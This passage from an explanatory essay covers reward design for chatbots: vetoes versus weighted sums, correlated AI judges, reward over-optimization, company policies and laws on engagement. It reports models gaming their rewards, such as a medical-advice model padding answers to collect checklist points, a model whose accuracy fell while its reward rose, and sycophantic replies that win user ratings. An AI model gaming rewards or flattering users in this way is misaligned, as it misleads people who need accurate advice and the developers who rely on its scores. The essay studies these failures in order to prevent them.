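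A constraint can also limit how far training pushes a reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues. They first trained models without the constraint to find the reward score at which a trusted measure of quality stopped improving, then trained new models only up to that score. The method requires a trusted measure of quality, which developers lack for personal advice.

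*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the difference between adding up points and requiring several things at once. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to give medical advice, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then scored the model on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly:

| How the researchers combined the criteria | Checklist score | Score on physicians' criteria |
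|---|---|---|
| No training on them | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups whose criteria must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum learned to collect easy points. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The incentive was visible before training, since adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

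In the grouped version, the model earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This improved both scores, but the advice was still less appropriate than before training. Points from one group could still make up for failing another. The scores came from an AI judge applying the physicians' criteria, so they don't measure what would have happened to patients.

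Vetoes also have drawbacks. If ten independent vetoes each wrongly reject 5 per cent of good answers, together they reject about 40 per cent. If every attempt at a difficult question fails, all of them score zero, and the model learns nothing about which came closest.

### Signals with the same blind spot

Suppose the developer in the café example replaces the outside rating with the user's own rating of the answer's honesty. The "sure thing" answer might score 0.8, above the floor. Similarly, sycophantic replies scored higher on moral trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

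Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of one judge's errors and ρ is the correlation between judges. With ten independent judges, the variance falls to a tenth. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to 0.55, so the ten are worth fewer than two independent judges. Even a million such judges would be worth no more than two.

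Agreement among the judges can't reveal a shared error. If all of them give flattery an undeserved extra point, their scores look exactly as they would if flattery deserved it. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer needs outside evidence or further assumptions to tell these cases apart. Their analysis also offers some support for using the scores for testing rather than for heavier selection. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on how much the winning score overstates quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises the part of that limit due to selection by about 73 per cent.

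Training experiments have run into the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, but some persisted because all the models made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgement of several AI evaluators. The model's accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

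Hearts, satisfaction ratings and return visits all come from the chatbot's user, so a chatbot that wins the user over can raise all three. A better combination would include evidence from someone outside the conversation, or from a source that persuasion can't change, such as a booking record.

### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company still tracks retention, by checking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

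OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording leaves OpenAI to decide which time benefits the user. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that training can accidentally teach them to go against it. Its own tests show newer models complying better. Those tests measure behaviour in sample scenarios, so they are evidence about the models but not about the rewards used in training or the effects on users.

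OpenAI changed its launch rules more concretely after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Its earlier safety tests could block a release, but they focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and the company only weighed testers' unease against good results. In May 2025 it committed to treating problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users like the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and an opt-in early trial to collect user feedback.

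This replaces something like a weighted sum with a veto, which is the right change if the people holding the veto use it. OpenAI announced the change within days of withdrawing the update, so the announcement is evidence of the policy but not of its results.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI later added emotional reliance to the safety risks it considers, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions break reminders during long sessions and a council of wellbeing experts. The reminders may shorten sessions, but they don't change the behavior the model has already learned.

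OpenAI has also asked users about their wellbeing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in autumn 2024, alongside their month-long study. That was a research project, not a regular check before each release. A company that repeated such a survey at every launch would learn more about slow effects, but it could word its own survey in its favour more easily than an outside survey of regret.

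Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude shouldn't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. This standard is much better than return visits but harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting replies by the scores of one of Anthropic's reward models didn't filter out disempowering ones, so a developer can have the right aim but lack a reward that enforces it.

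### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not restrict which signals developers may train on.

California came closer to regulating the objective itself. A 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize engagement over its safety rules or validation over accuracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October and signed a narrower law, SB 243. That law includes a requirement to remind children to take a break at least every three hours, but a company could meet this requirement and still reward its chatbot for keeping children talking.
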